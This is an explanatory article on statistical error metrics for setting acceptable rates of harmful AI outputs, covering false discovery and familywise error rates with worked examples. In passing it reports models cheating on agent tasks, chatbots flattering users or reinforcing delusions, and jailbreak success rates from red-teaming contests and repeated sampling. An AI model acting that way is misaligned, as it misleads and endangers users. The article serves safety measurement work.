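# Choosing the error metric that defines an acceptable rate of harmful AI outputs

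## What is being counted when harmful outputs are given a rate

An error metric for harmful AI outputs is a procedure for turning a record of what an AI system produced into a number that can be compared with a limit. These systems are mostly chatbots and assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to generate text by training on huge amounts of it. Developers train them to decline dangerous requests and to treat people in distress with care. This training works most of the time, but people send these models billions of queries every day, so there are still many failures. Anyone who calls a deployed system acceptably safe has therefore accepted some harmful outputs, and how many and how bad depends on how they count them.

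It is easy to measure harm in one way and set a standard that counts it in another. In November 2026 a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated child users harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The share rose to 82% when testers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards. The group said, "The stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once." That standard applies to the whole service, so cutting the share of harmful responses ten-thousandfold would not meet it.

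### The parts of a rate

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for such measurements: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For harmful outputs, the concept is a stated rule for what counts as harm. The instances are the units being counted, which can be outputs, conversations, users, attempts, days of service, or runs of an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps). The population determines which of those units are included in the denominator. The amount is the measure, such as a share, an average or a probability.

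A judge, either a person or another AI model, also has to apply the rule. If some harms are worse than others, a severity scale has to assign each a number. A rate can't be called acceptable or unacceptable until somebody sets a target level, the highest value they will tolerate.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a conversation could distort a user's picture of reality, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Each conversation was rated on a four-level scale. At "none" the assistant gives accurate information, at "mild" it flatters the user or lets a small factual error pass, at "moderate" it validates questionable beliefs, and at "severe" it confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information. A language model did the rating, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a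 human's. That is a loose standard for a rate that counts only severe cases, because it treats a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. Counted by conversation, severe cases made up 0.076% of the total, or about 76,000 a day for a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day.

The rate for the same transcripts changes with the rule used to count them. The 0.076% figure is for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs. When the researchers counted only those with signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief, they found 0.048%. They think the true figure is probably higher, since a person who later regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to the chat to say so.

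Many rules are much vaguer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines 160 prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether chatbots break their providers' usage policies. One of these supposedly harmful prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others concerned political activities. On the paper's reading of OpenAI's policy, answering one of the ten would clearly be a violation, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A system that helpfully answers all ten has a failure rate of 100% if every prompt counts as harmful, but on the paper's reading the rate is between 10% and 80%, depending on how many borderline cases count as violations.

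The four-step severity scale that Sharma and colleagues use ranks cases but doesn't specify how many mild cases equal a severe one. Any measure that averages harm needs that ratio, and it can't be read off the transcripts. Many tests avoid the problem by discarding severity. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated judge to score each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, then classes every answer scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful. An answer scored 0.75 therefore counts as much as one scored 1, while one scored 0.5 doesn't count at all.

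### Four families of measure, three systems

Four kinds of measure can summarize harmful outputs once they have labels and perhaps severities. The false discovery rate is the expected share of harmful outputs among those a system releases as safe. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one harmful output in a stated set, such as everything one user receives in a day. Expected loss is the average severity over all outputs, with harmless ones counted as zero. Tail-risk measures cover only the worst outputs. Value at risk (VaR) is the severity that only a stated small fraction of outputs exceeds, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average severity within that fraction.

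Different error metrics can give very different results for the same systems. Suppose three systems each serve 1 million users a day and give every user 10 outputs, for a daily total of 10 million outputs per system. None of them refuses any requests. System A makes 1,000 harmful outputs a day, each of severity 1. System B makes 10, each of severity 100. System C makes 100 of severity 5, all to speakers of one language, who receive 1% of its outputs.

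| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs a day | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Severity of each | 1 | 100 | 5 |
| Harmful share of all outputs | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that a user gets at least one in a day | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Total harm a day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Average severity of the worst 10 outputs | 1 | 100 | 5 |

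B is the safest by the per-output rate (harmful outputs divided by all outputs), with a rate one tenth of C's and one hundredth of A's. The false discovery rate gives the same figures because the systems refuse nothing and so release every output. The chance per user also ranks them in the same order. C is the safest by total harm, and also by expected loss, which divides each total by the same 10 million outputs and so keeps the same order. If only the 10 worst outputs of the day matter, A is the safest and B does very badly.

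So each system comes first on at least one metric, and two people could agree on every transcript and severity score but still recommend different systems.

The tie between A and B in total harm is somewhat suspect, since it depends on B's outputs being scored at 100. At 50, B would tie with C, and at 200, it would be twice as bad as A. The per-output rate doesn't depend on these scores, but it gives every harmful output the same weight. That is also a severity judgement, and a strange one if B's outputs help someone make a poison and A's are merely rude. C's overall figure is middling, but its rate within its one language is 1 in 1,000, ten times A's.

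### Changing the unit

On the same day, System A has a harmful-output rate of 1 in 10,000 per output and about 1 in 1,000 per user, because a user who receives 10 outputs has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10, or about 0.001, of getting at least one harmful output. Per day of service, the rate is 100% for all three systems, because each produces at least one harmful output every day.

That calculation assumes harmful outputs reach users independently of one another. If A's 1,000 harmful outputs all went to 100 people, ten each, the per-user rate would be 1 in 10,000.

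Real failures cluster. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of its safety tests, includes a November 2026 contest in which members of the public tried to make AI models misbehave. They made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308, or 2.8%, succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. The average participant made over 1,200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically anyone who tried that often would have succeeded at least once. Presumably many participants gave up early and some were more skilled than others.

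The same tracker reports different hazards in different units. OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% for chemical misuse and 0.8% for cheating on tasks. The first figure is the chance that an attacker breaks the safeguards in one attempt, and the second is the share of ordinary agent runs in which the model cheated, so the lower score doesn't show that cheating is the rarer problem.

Companies' figures for real traffic also depend on the unit. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly active users but 0.01% of messages. For signs of unhealthy emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. These are signs of distress among users, not harmful outputs, but the choice of unit has the same effect. OpenAI published both numbers, but a company could publish only the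 smaller one without saying anything false.

The unit being counted changes most when an attack gets repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that had reported success rates of 89% for one method of attacking chatbots and 31% for another. The 31% came from a single response to each harmful request, while the 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and keeping the one scored as most harmful. A request with a 1% chance of success on one try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the two rates are a poor guide to which method works better.

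Two models with the same rate of harmful responses on single outputs can also have different rates when each query is repeated. When Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to a set of models and took one output for each, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 outputs per query, the share of queries with at least one harmful response was 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. The single-output rate matters more for ordinary users, who ask once or twice, and the repeated-output rate matters more for attackers, who can use a script to ask ten thousand times.

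The average number of harmful outputs also differs from the chance of at least one, though the two are nearly equal when the average is small. If a user receives 10 outputs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, the average is 0.001 harmful outputs per user, almost exactly the chance of getting any. The average becomes a poor estimate of that chance as it approaches one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and treat the average of one harmful output a day as though it were the probability of at least one, which is about 63%.

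### Changing the denominator

Even when the unit is fixed, the rate depends on which units are counted. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with openly harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and had native speakers score the answers. In English, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-32B both gave harmful answers to 13% of all prompts. As a share of the prompts they did not refuse, the figures were 41% for Gemini and 20% for Qwen, because Gemini had refused 69% of the prompts and Qwen only 34%. The two models are therefore tied for someone worried about what an attacker can extract, but Gemini is twice as bad for someone who wants to know how far to trust the answers that do come through.

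The choice of cases matters even more. In 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated over 50,000 conversations between AI models and users in a mental health crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These rates are far higher than the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found, but Sharma and colleagues measured a week of consumer traffic, about 40% of it software development, while Transluce used 157 invented users, many of whom represent difficult edge cases. OpenAI warns that error rates on its own hard tests do not represent average traffic, and Chouldechova and colleagues caution in their template paper that anyone who estimates everyday prevalence from adversarial tests will probably overestimate it vastly.

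The opposite danger is that low-risk conversations dilute the rate. About 8% of the Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software development. If a million programmers started using a chatbot, its overall rate would fall even though its conversations about relationships were no safer.

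### Wrongful refusals

A system that refuses every request has a harmful-output rate of zero. Refusing a request that the system should have answered is also an error, called a wrongful refusal, but none of the four families counts it unless somebody builds it in. A system can also be useless without refusing. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 1% of the Yoruba prompts and refused about 1%, but Anyanwu and colleagues found that it had understood only 8% of them.

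Suppose the developer of System A adds a filter that catches 99% of harmful outputs and mistakenly blocks 1% of harmless ones. The filter stops 990 of the 1,000 harmful outputs, and the rate among released answers drops to about 1 in a million, the same as B's. It also blocks about 100,000 harmless answers a day, roughly 100 for every harmful one. OpenAI compares this to medical screening, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if the disease affects one person in 10,000. The rate of harmful outputs doesn't include wrongful refusals, so it can't be used to judge whether avoiding 990 outputs of severity 1 justifies 100,000 such refusals. Wrongful refusals need a separate rate, calculated as a share of the requests that should have been answered.

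### Measure, level and confidence

"At most 1 in 100,000" sounds like a complete safety requirement, but it gives only a level. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, keep the parts separate. They call the score of a single output its loss, and any summary of the losses across a whole population of outputs a risk. The average is one such summary; VaR and CVaR are others. A requirement then has the form

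P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where R is the chosen measure, α the target level and 1 − δ the confidence with which the developer must show that the system meets it. In their example, an organisation wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of a chatbot's outputs have a toxicity score below 0.05. The measure is value at risk at the 92.5% mark, the level is 0.05 and the confidence is 95%.

A per-output limit of 1 in 50,000 admits B and C and excludes A. Tightening it to 1 in 500,000 excludes C as well. But no per-output limit can admit A and exclude B, because B has the lower rate. Someone who thinks B is more dangerous than A therefore has to change the measure rather than the limit.

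Confidence depends on the evidence about a system. The formula includes a probability because a developer tests only a sample of outputs, which can, by chance, make an unsafe system look safe. A test of 10,000 outputs from System A, for example, has a 37% chance of containing no harmful outputs. More test data would make the developer more confident in its estimate of A's rate, but would not make A any safer.

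In the chatbot example, the share of safe outputs is 92.5%, which is easy to confuse with the 95% in such a requirement. For a service of A's size, the other 7.5% would be 750,000 outputs a day, with no limit on how toxic they are.

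## The share of released answers that are harmful

The false discovery rate is a statistical measure that Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed, in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, for researchers who test many hypotheses at once. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "this drug has no effect", and produces a p-value, which is the chance of seeing results at least as extreme as the actual ones if the null hypothesis were true. Rejecting the null hypothesis counts as a discovery. At the usual p-value cutoff of 0.05, a researcher who tests 1,000 drugs that have no effect will make about 50 false discoveries.

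The older remedy was to limit the chance of making even one false discovery. Benjamini and Hochberg thought this was often stricter than necessary, because a few false findings among many true ones need not change the overall conclusion. Let R be the number of null hypotheses that a researcher rejects, and V the number rejected wrongly. Then

FDR = E[V / R]

where E means the average over many repetitions of the study, and V/R counts as zero if the researcher rejects nothing. The definition uses an average because no procedure can keep V/R below a limit every time. If every null hypothesis is true, a single rejection makes the share 100%.

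Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with a threshold of q × i/m, where q is the target rate. The researcher finds the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold, then rejects the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate stays at or below q.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied this to a trial comparing two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. They set q at 0.05. One group of results had 15 p-values, and the five smallest were as follows.

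| Rank | p-value | Line (0.05 × rank/15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 |

The fifth p-value and the ten after it are above their thresholds, so the procedure makes four discoveries. The simplest version of the older remedy, the Bonferroni correction, compares every p-value with 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and makes only three discoveries, leaving out the finding that fewer patients died.

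### An answer released as safe

Similarly, a filter that checks an AI model's draft answers tests the null hypothesis that each draft is harmful. It rejects that hypothesis when it releases the draft as safe. A discovery is a released answer and a false discovery is a harmful one, so the false discovery rate is the expected share of harmful answers among those users receive.

Filter developers usually report a different number, the share of harmful answers that the filter misses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that misses 30.1% of the harmful responses in the WildG benchmark (about 85) and wrongly flags 4.9% of the safe ones (about 69). These figures imply roughly 280 harmful responses and 1,400 safe ones. A service that released everything the filter passed would release about 1,420 answers, and 6% of them would be harmful. On the XSTest-R benchmark, the filter misses 6.4% of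 harmful responses, and by the same arithmetic 1.4% of the released answers would be harmful.

The harmful share also depends on the share of drafts reaching the filter that are harmful. If only 1 draft in 10,000 were harmful and the filter's two error rates on WildG stayed the same, about 1 in 32,000 released answers would be harmful instead of 6%, even though the filter would be no better at spotting harm. A false discovery rate therefore describes a filter and its traffic together. The miss rate depends less on the traffic, but it doesn't measure how likely the answer on a user's screen is to be harmful.

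### Harm per request and harm per released answer

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish two ways of averaging the harm that gets through. Let L be the risk of an answer, a number from 0 to 1 that nobody knows at the moment of release. Let ψ be 1 if the system releases the answer and 0 if it withholds it. For a batch of m requests, the two measures are

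marginal deployment risk = E[Lψ]

selective deployment risk = E[(L₁ψ₁ + … + Lₘψₘ) / max(1, ψ₁ + … + ψₘ)]

The marginal risk is the average of L over all requests, with withheld answers counted as zero, while the selective risk is the average over released answers only. If L is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the selective risk is the false discovery rate.

The two measures can rank a pair of filters in opposite orders.

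| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers released | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers released | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful share of requests | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Harmful share of released answers | 0.22% | 1% |

Only filter 2 meets a limit of 0.15% on marginal risk, and only filter 1 meets a limit of 0.5% on selective risk. Filter 2 releases half as many harmful answers per request as filter 1, but each answer it releases is 4.5 times as likely to be harmful.

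Filter 2 may be no better than chance at telling harmful drafts from harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 drafts were harmful. A system that released 1,000 drafts at random would release 10 harmful ones on average, as many as filter 2, which withholds 8,910 harmless drafts. Filter 1 stops 80 of the 100 harmful drafts and withholds only 920 harmless ones. Refusing more requests always lowers the marginal risk, even if the system picks them at random, but random refusals don't change the harmful share of released answers. To lower that share, a developer has to separate harmful drafts from harmless ones or add easy harmless answers to the total.

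Bai and Jin recommend the marginal measure for someone with a fixed risk budget, and the selective measure for someone who wants to release only low-risk cases. One of their examples is a hospital that uses a language model to draft radiology reports. A doctor there needs to know how far to trust the reports that reach the ward, and knowing that the system withheld thousands of others doesn't help with that. The same is true for most people who ask a chatbot for advice.

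The selective measure has a weakness too, because a batch with no released answers counts as zero. If filter 2 processes its 10,000 requests in batches of one, 9,000 batches release nothing, 990 release a harmless answer and 10 release a harmful one. The average over batches is 0.10%, although 1% of the released answers are harmful. For batches of one, the two measures are identical. Bai and Jin note that the selective risk approaches the average risk of a released answer as batches grow. A developer who promises a false discovery rate below some limit should therefore say how large the batches are.

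### From labelled examples to a release decision

Since nobody knows L before release, a developer has to estimate it from calibration data, in this case past answers whose risk a judge has already scored. The system also needs a score that predicts the risk of each new answer. To keep the marginal risk at or below a target α, Bai and Jin's method releases a new answer if

(1 + total risk of the calibration answers with the same or a lower score) / (n + 1) ≤ α

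where n is the number of calibration answers. The 1 on top treats the new answer as if it had the maximum risk. With 9,999 calibration answers and a target of 0.1%, the total may be as high as 9. The system therefore releases answers with low scores, up to the point where the calibration answers below them contain more than 9 units of harm.

The limit holds even if the score is inaccurate, though a poor score makes the system withhold more answers. The method does need new answers to resemble the calibration answers, as if both came from one shuffled pool. Bai and Jin can correct for a change in the mix of requests if the developer can estimate it. It is harder to correct for an attacker who searches for prompts that get harmful answers past the score, since old traffic may contain nothing like those prompts. The amount of calibration data also determines how strict the target can be. With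 999 examples, the fraction is never below 1/1,000, so the system can meet a stricter target only by releasing nothing.

This rule is a special case of a more general one that uses e-values. An e-value, e, is a nonnegative number that the system computes for each answer so that E[L × e] ≤ 1. A large e-value is evidence of low risk, because if large e-values often came with high risks, the average of L × e would exceed 1. The system releases an answer when e is at least 1/α. Then α × e is at least 1 for every released answer, so Lψ is at most α × L × e, whose average is at most α.

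For the selective risk, Bai and Jin use e-BH, a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values. It ranks the m answers from largest to smallest e-value and releases the top k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(αk). For five answers with e-values of 40, 30, 18, 11 and 1, and a target α of 10%, the thresholds for k = 1 to 5 are 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and 10. The third e-value meets its threshold but the fourth and fifth do not, so the system releases three answers. The marginal rule uses a threshold of 10 for every answer, so under that rule the system releases four.

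Oddly, whether the system releases an answer depends on the other answers in the batch. If the answer with an e-value of 40 had arrived with four answers whose e-values were 1, it would have fallen below the threshold of 50 and the system would have withheld it. The system therefore has to collect the whole batch before deciding, which is tolerable for X-rays that can wait until the evening but awkward for a chatbot whose users expect a reply in seconds.

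Bai and Jin tried both rules on machine-written chest X-ray reports. They measured risk by comparing each report with an expert's and taking a weighted count of wrong findings. Each of their 100 runs used 100 reports for calibration and 200 for testing, and the average risk stayed within the target for both measures. These results support the theory, but 100 calibration reports are too few for a marginal target below about 1% of the maximum risk. That limit is much looser than the rates chatbot developers discuss.

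### The same share under another name

A filter can also count blocked cases as positives, so that a harmful case it lets through is a false omission. Messoudi and Mansar (2026) take this approach in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, which studies fast models that return a score instead of text and that developers use to allow or block inputs automatically. They limit the false omission rate, which is the probability that an allowed input is harmful. This is nearly the same as the false discovery rate of a filter that releases inputs as safe, but it is a rate for the whole population rather than an average over batches, so batches with no released inputs can't lower it.

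Bai and Jin keep an average below α, whereas Messoudi and Mansar want 90% confidence that the chosen threshold keeps the rate below α. Zollo and colleagues use the same form of requirement. Messoudi and Mansar test candidate thresholds in an order fixed beforehand. For each one, they count the calibration inputs it would allow and how many of those are harmful. If a harmful count that low would have at most a 10% chance of occurring when the true rate is above α, they certify the threshold and move to the next. They stop at the first failure, and if no threshold passes, the system blocks everything. With α at 5%, certifying a threshold requires at least 45 allowed inputs, even if none of them is harmful.

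They compared this with two simpler policies on six datasets, with limits from 5% to 50%. The naive policy treats the model's score as a probability and blocks anything that scores at or above the limit. On test data, it exceeded the limit in 42% of cases. The empirical policy picks the most permissive threshold that met the limit on the calibration data, and it exceeded the limit in 51.7% of cases. That is about what one would expect, because a threshold set as close to the limit as the data permit can exceed it with a little bad luck. The certified thresholds exceeded the limit in 7.8% of cases.

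Some of the naive failures were very large. On one moderation dataset, 60.9% of the inputs that one model allowed were harmful, although the limit was 15%. But certification often produced no usable threshold, and at the 5% limit it succeeded for only 10 of 47 model-dataset pairs. Two of the six datasets were about document search, and in the other four between 44% and 67% of the inputs were harmful. These results are good evidence against trusting a model's own probabilities, but they don't show that anyone could certify a rate of 1 in 100,000.

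All these methods require the developer to choose the level before looking at the data. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) lets the user choose it afterwards. For each possible number of selections k, it estimates the false share as m divided by the product of k and the k-th e-value, capped at 100%. The five e-values above give the following choices.

| Answers released | Estimated harmful share |
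|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 11.4% |
| 5 | 100% |

The user may pick any row, for any reason, and the true share divided by the estimated share is still guaranteed to average at most 1. This guarantee requires e-values that are not tuned to one target level. Bai and Jin's e-values are tuned this way, so Zhu and Simeone use a different formula. They also extend the method to risks between 0 and 1. Their real-world tests used job placement records, molecules and shuttle sensor readings, not chatbot answers.

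Choosing afterwards is a poor way to set a safety limit, though it makes sense for a drug company with money to test exactly 50 compounds. A developer that finds it can't meet 10% can release four answers and truthfully report 11.4%, even though nobody had agreed that 11.4% was acceptable.

### When a discovery is a reported fault

In an audit, "discovery" has the opposite meaning. It is a fault that the auditor reports in a model, and the null hypothesis is that the fault is absent. A false discovery rate of 10% means that, on average, one reported fault in ten isn't real. Limiting this rate protects the developer from false accusations and engineers from chasing nonexistent problems, but it doesn't limit harm to users. A filter that releases nothing and an audit that reports nothing both have a false discovery rate of zero, but only the filter prevents harm, because the audit leaves the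 model unchanged.

False reports are a problem for automated audits. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search other models for patterns of behaviour. The five tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and situations in which an image model draws mostly right-handed people. No list of true patterns exists for such models, so the researchers checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated the false share from the results. When the agents relied on their own judgement, between about 40% and nearly all of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the search method.

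Adding a statistical test and e-BH brought the rate down to around the 10% target, but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. Part of the loss occurs because the auditor must fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If an auditor allows for 100 hypotheses and tests only 20, the evidence threshold for each is five times as high as necessary. The researchers' own method, DISCO, bases the threshold on the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee valid, the usual version shows the searching agent only a rough band for the strength of the evidence so far, and hides the target model's outputs when the agent chooses what to test next. DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same 10% guarantee.

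Madras and colleagues had no complete list of patterns to find, so they could count true discoveries but not calculate the share of real patterns that each method missed. In a safety audit, users would most want to know that share.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how often their audit misses a real pattern. Their procedure, JANUS, takes a list of yes/no properties of test questions, such as whether a question is long, and compares the model's error rate on questions with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes/no labels to make decoys, which show how large a gap can arise by chance. Suppose 10 of 200 decoys have a gap above some cutoff. By chance alone, about 0.5 of 10 real properties would too. If six of the real properties do, the estimated false share is 0.5/6, or about 8%, which is within the procedure's 10% limit. To pass, a property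 must also show a gap of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on a separate set of held-back questions.

One test with a known difficulty built in required Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code by following links between tables. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five involved long chains of lookups, where the error rate was 65%, compared with 7.5% for short chains. The sixth was a lower error rate when the relevant rows came late in the tables. JANUS confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks.

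Those empty results are weak evidence because JANUS often misses real differences. In simulations where one group of questions had an error rate of 55% and the rest 40%, it confirmed the difference less than 10% of the time. The gap had to be about 36 to 47 percentage points for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of runs. JANUS also has no formal guarantee on its false discovery rate. In simulated audits with no real patterns, it confirmed at least one false pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of audits, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure followed by the same final check.

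These audits looked for wrong answers, and harmful ones are usually much rarer. In the earlier comparison, all of System C's harmful outputs go to speakers of one language, at a rate of 1 in 1,000. That makes the gap between that language and the others 0.1 percentage points, a hundredth of the smallest gap JANUS will report. An auditor could therefore run JANUS on System C and miss the gap without making any false discoveries.

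### Severity and total volume

One objection to the false discovery rate is that it counts every harmful answer equally, which is why it rates System B, with its few grave outputs, far better than System A. Bai and Jin address this by allowing L to take values other than 0 and 1. Statisticians have long weighted hypotheses when some errors are more serious than others, and in this method an answer's severity acts as a weight that is unknown until after release.

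The reply works, but it changes the measure to average severity. A and B tie on that measure, and one terrible answer among millions of harmless ones can still have almost no effect on it. The scale also needs a maximum, because the proofs assume that no risk exceeds 1. If B later produced something ten times worse than anything on the scale, the developer would have to reduce every other score to fit it in.

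The other objection is that the false discovery rate ignores the total number of harmful answers. Filter 1 releases 20 harmful answers in 9,000. If the service grew ten-thousandfold, it would release 200,000 in 90 million, and its false discovery rate would not change. Benjamini and Hochberg chose this property deliberately, reasoning that a wrong rejection matters less the more hypotheses a researcher rejects. That reasoning suits their example of screening chemicals for new drugs, where false leads matter in proportion to their share of the follow-up work. It doesn't suit harm to people, because someone who follows dangerous medical advice from a chatbot is no better off when millions of others get good answers.

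Bai and Jin offer a partial answer here too, because limiting the marginal risk to α also limits the expected total risk over m requests to αm. A developer can keep that limit constant by lowering α as traffic grows. To allow an expected total of up to 10 harmful answers a day, α would be 1 in 1,000 for a service with 10,000 daily requests and 1 in a million for one with 10 million. But α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1) if the system is to release anything, so the larger service would need at least 999,999 labelled answers. Days with no harmful answers would still be very rare with an expected total of 10, so a developer who wants such days has to limit the chance of any error instead.

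## The chance of at least one harmful output

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one error in a stated family of cases. The statistician John Tukey developed it in 1953 for groups of hypothesis tests, and it is the older measure that Benjamini and Hochberg found too strict for many purposes. If V is the number of harmful outputs in the family, then

FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

Suppose every output has the same probability ε of being harmful, and outputs fail independently, so that one harmful output makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that a single output is harmless is 1 − ε, and the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − ε)^n. Therefore

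P(V ≥ 1) = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

Suppose a service produces 10 million outputs a day and its developer will accept a 5% chance of at least one harmful output in a day. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives an ε of about 5 in a billion. For a 5% chance over a year, or 3.65 billion outputs, ε has to be about 1.4 in 100 billion. System B has the lowest rate of the three systems in the earlier comparison, at 1 in a million, but that is still about 200 times too high for the daily target. System B would average 10 harmful outputs a day and have a day with none about once in 60 years.

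Independence is a doubtful assumption for a chatbot, because one flaw can produce the same bad answer for everyone who asks a similar question. The developer can instead use the union bound, which doesn't require independence. Under this bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so P(V ≥ 1) ≤ nε. With n = 10 million and ε = 5 in a billion, the bound is 5%, almost the same as the result of the exact formula. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of tests, is based on the same bound.

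When failures tend to happen together, the true familywise rate is usually lower than the independence formula predicts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs for a difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. The formula gives a 26.5% chance of at least one false alarm. The simulated rate was 19.2%, because the comparisons shared models and so tended to produce false alarms together. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%.

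The same reasoning applies to an AI agent whose run fails if any of its steps fails. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) has the operator divide a total error budget among the steps, with the union bound as the baseline guarantee. Dependence between steps helps here, because two steps that each fail 10% of the time give a 19% chance of a failed run if they fail independently, but only 10% if they always fail together. According to the paper, the same dependence would hurt a system with redundant parts. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful drafts let 1% through if their misses are independent, and 10% if they miss the same drafts.

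### Which outputs form the family

A 5% target can be easy or practically impossible to meet, depending on the family of outputs it covers. The table shows this for System A, whose rate of harmful outputs is 1 in 10,000, assuming that outputs are independent.

| Family | Outputs | System A's chance of at least one harmful output | Rate needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 20 |
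| One conversation | 5 | 0.05% | 1 in 98 |
| One user's day | 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 195 |
| One agent run | 200 | 2% | 1 in 3,900 |
| One user's year | 3,650 | 31% | 1 in 71,000 |
| The service's day | 10 million | practically 100% | 1 in 195 million |
| The service's year | 3.65 billion | practically 100% | 1 in 71 billion |

System A meets the target for a single agent run but misses it badly for a year of one user's outputs. A 5% limit on "any harmful output" therefore means very little until the developer specifies the family, the set of outputs that the limit covers.

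The sensible family depends on who bears the harm. Someone asking about their medication cares about the answers they will receive, so a reasonable family is all the answers they get in one conversation or one year. If the worry is that a chatbot might help someone start an epidemic, an answer to any user could harm the same people, so the family has to be the whole deployment. Arguably it should include other developers' deployments too, because if ten developers each keep their yearly chance of such an answer to 5%, the chance that at least one of them fails is about 40%.

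### Outputs that keep coming

A deployed system also has no fixed number of outputs. If outputs are independent, then for any fixed ε above zero, the chance of no harmful output, (1 − ε)^n, approaches zero as n grows. A service that just meets the 5% daily target has a better than even chance of at least one harmful output within two weeks. Its chance of going a year without one is about 1 in 135 million.

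To keep the total chance of a harmful output within 5% forever, the developer has to keep lowering the chance it allows each day. One schedule allows a chance of 0.05/(t × (t + 1)) on day t. That is 2.5% on the first day, 0.8% on the second, 0.05% on the tenth and about 1 in 2.7 million on day 365. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however long the service runs, so by the union bound the chance of at least one harmful output never exceeds 5% either.

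*Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) studies this problem for hypothesis tests that arrive one at a time in an unbounded sequence. Bonferroni extends easily to such a sequence, and Tian and Ramdas design adaptive methods that make more discoveries when the tests are independent or depend only on others close to them in time. For a filter, a discovery is a released answer. Under a shrinking error budget, the filter needs increasingly strong evidence to release an answer, so a user in the service's third year could be refused an answer that someone else got in its first week.

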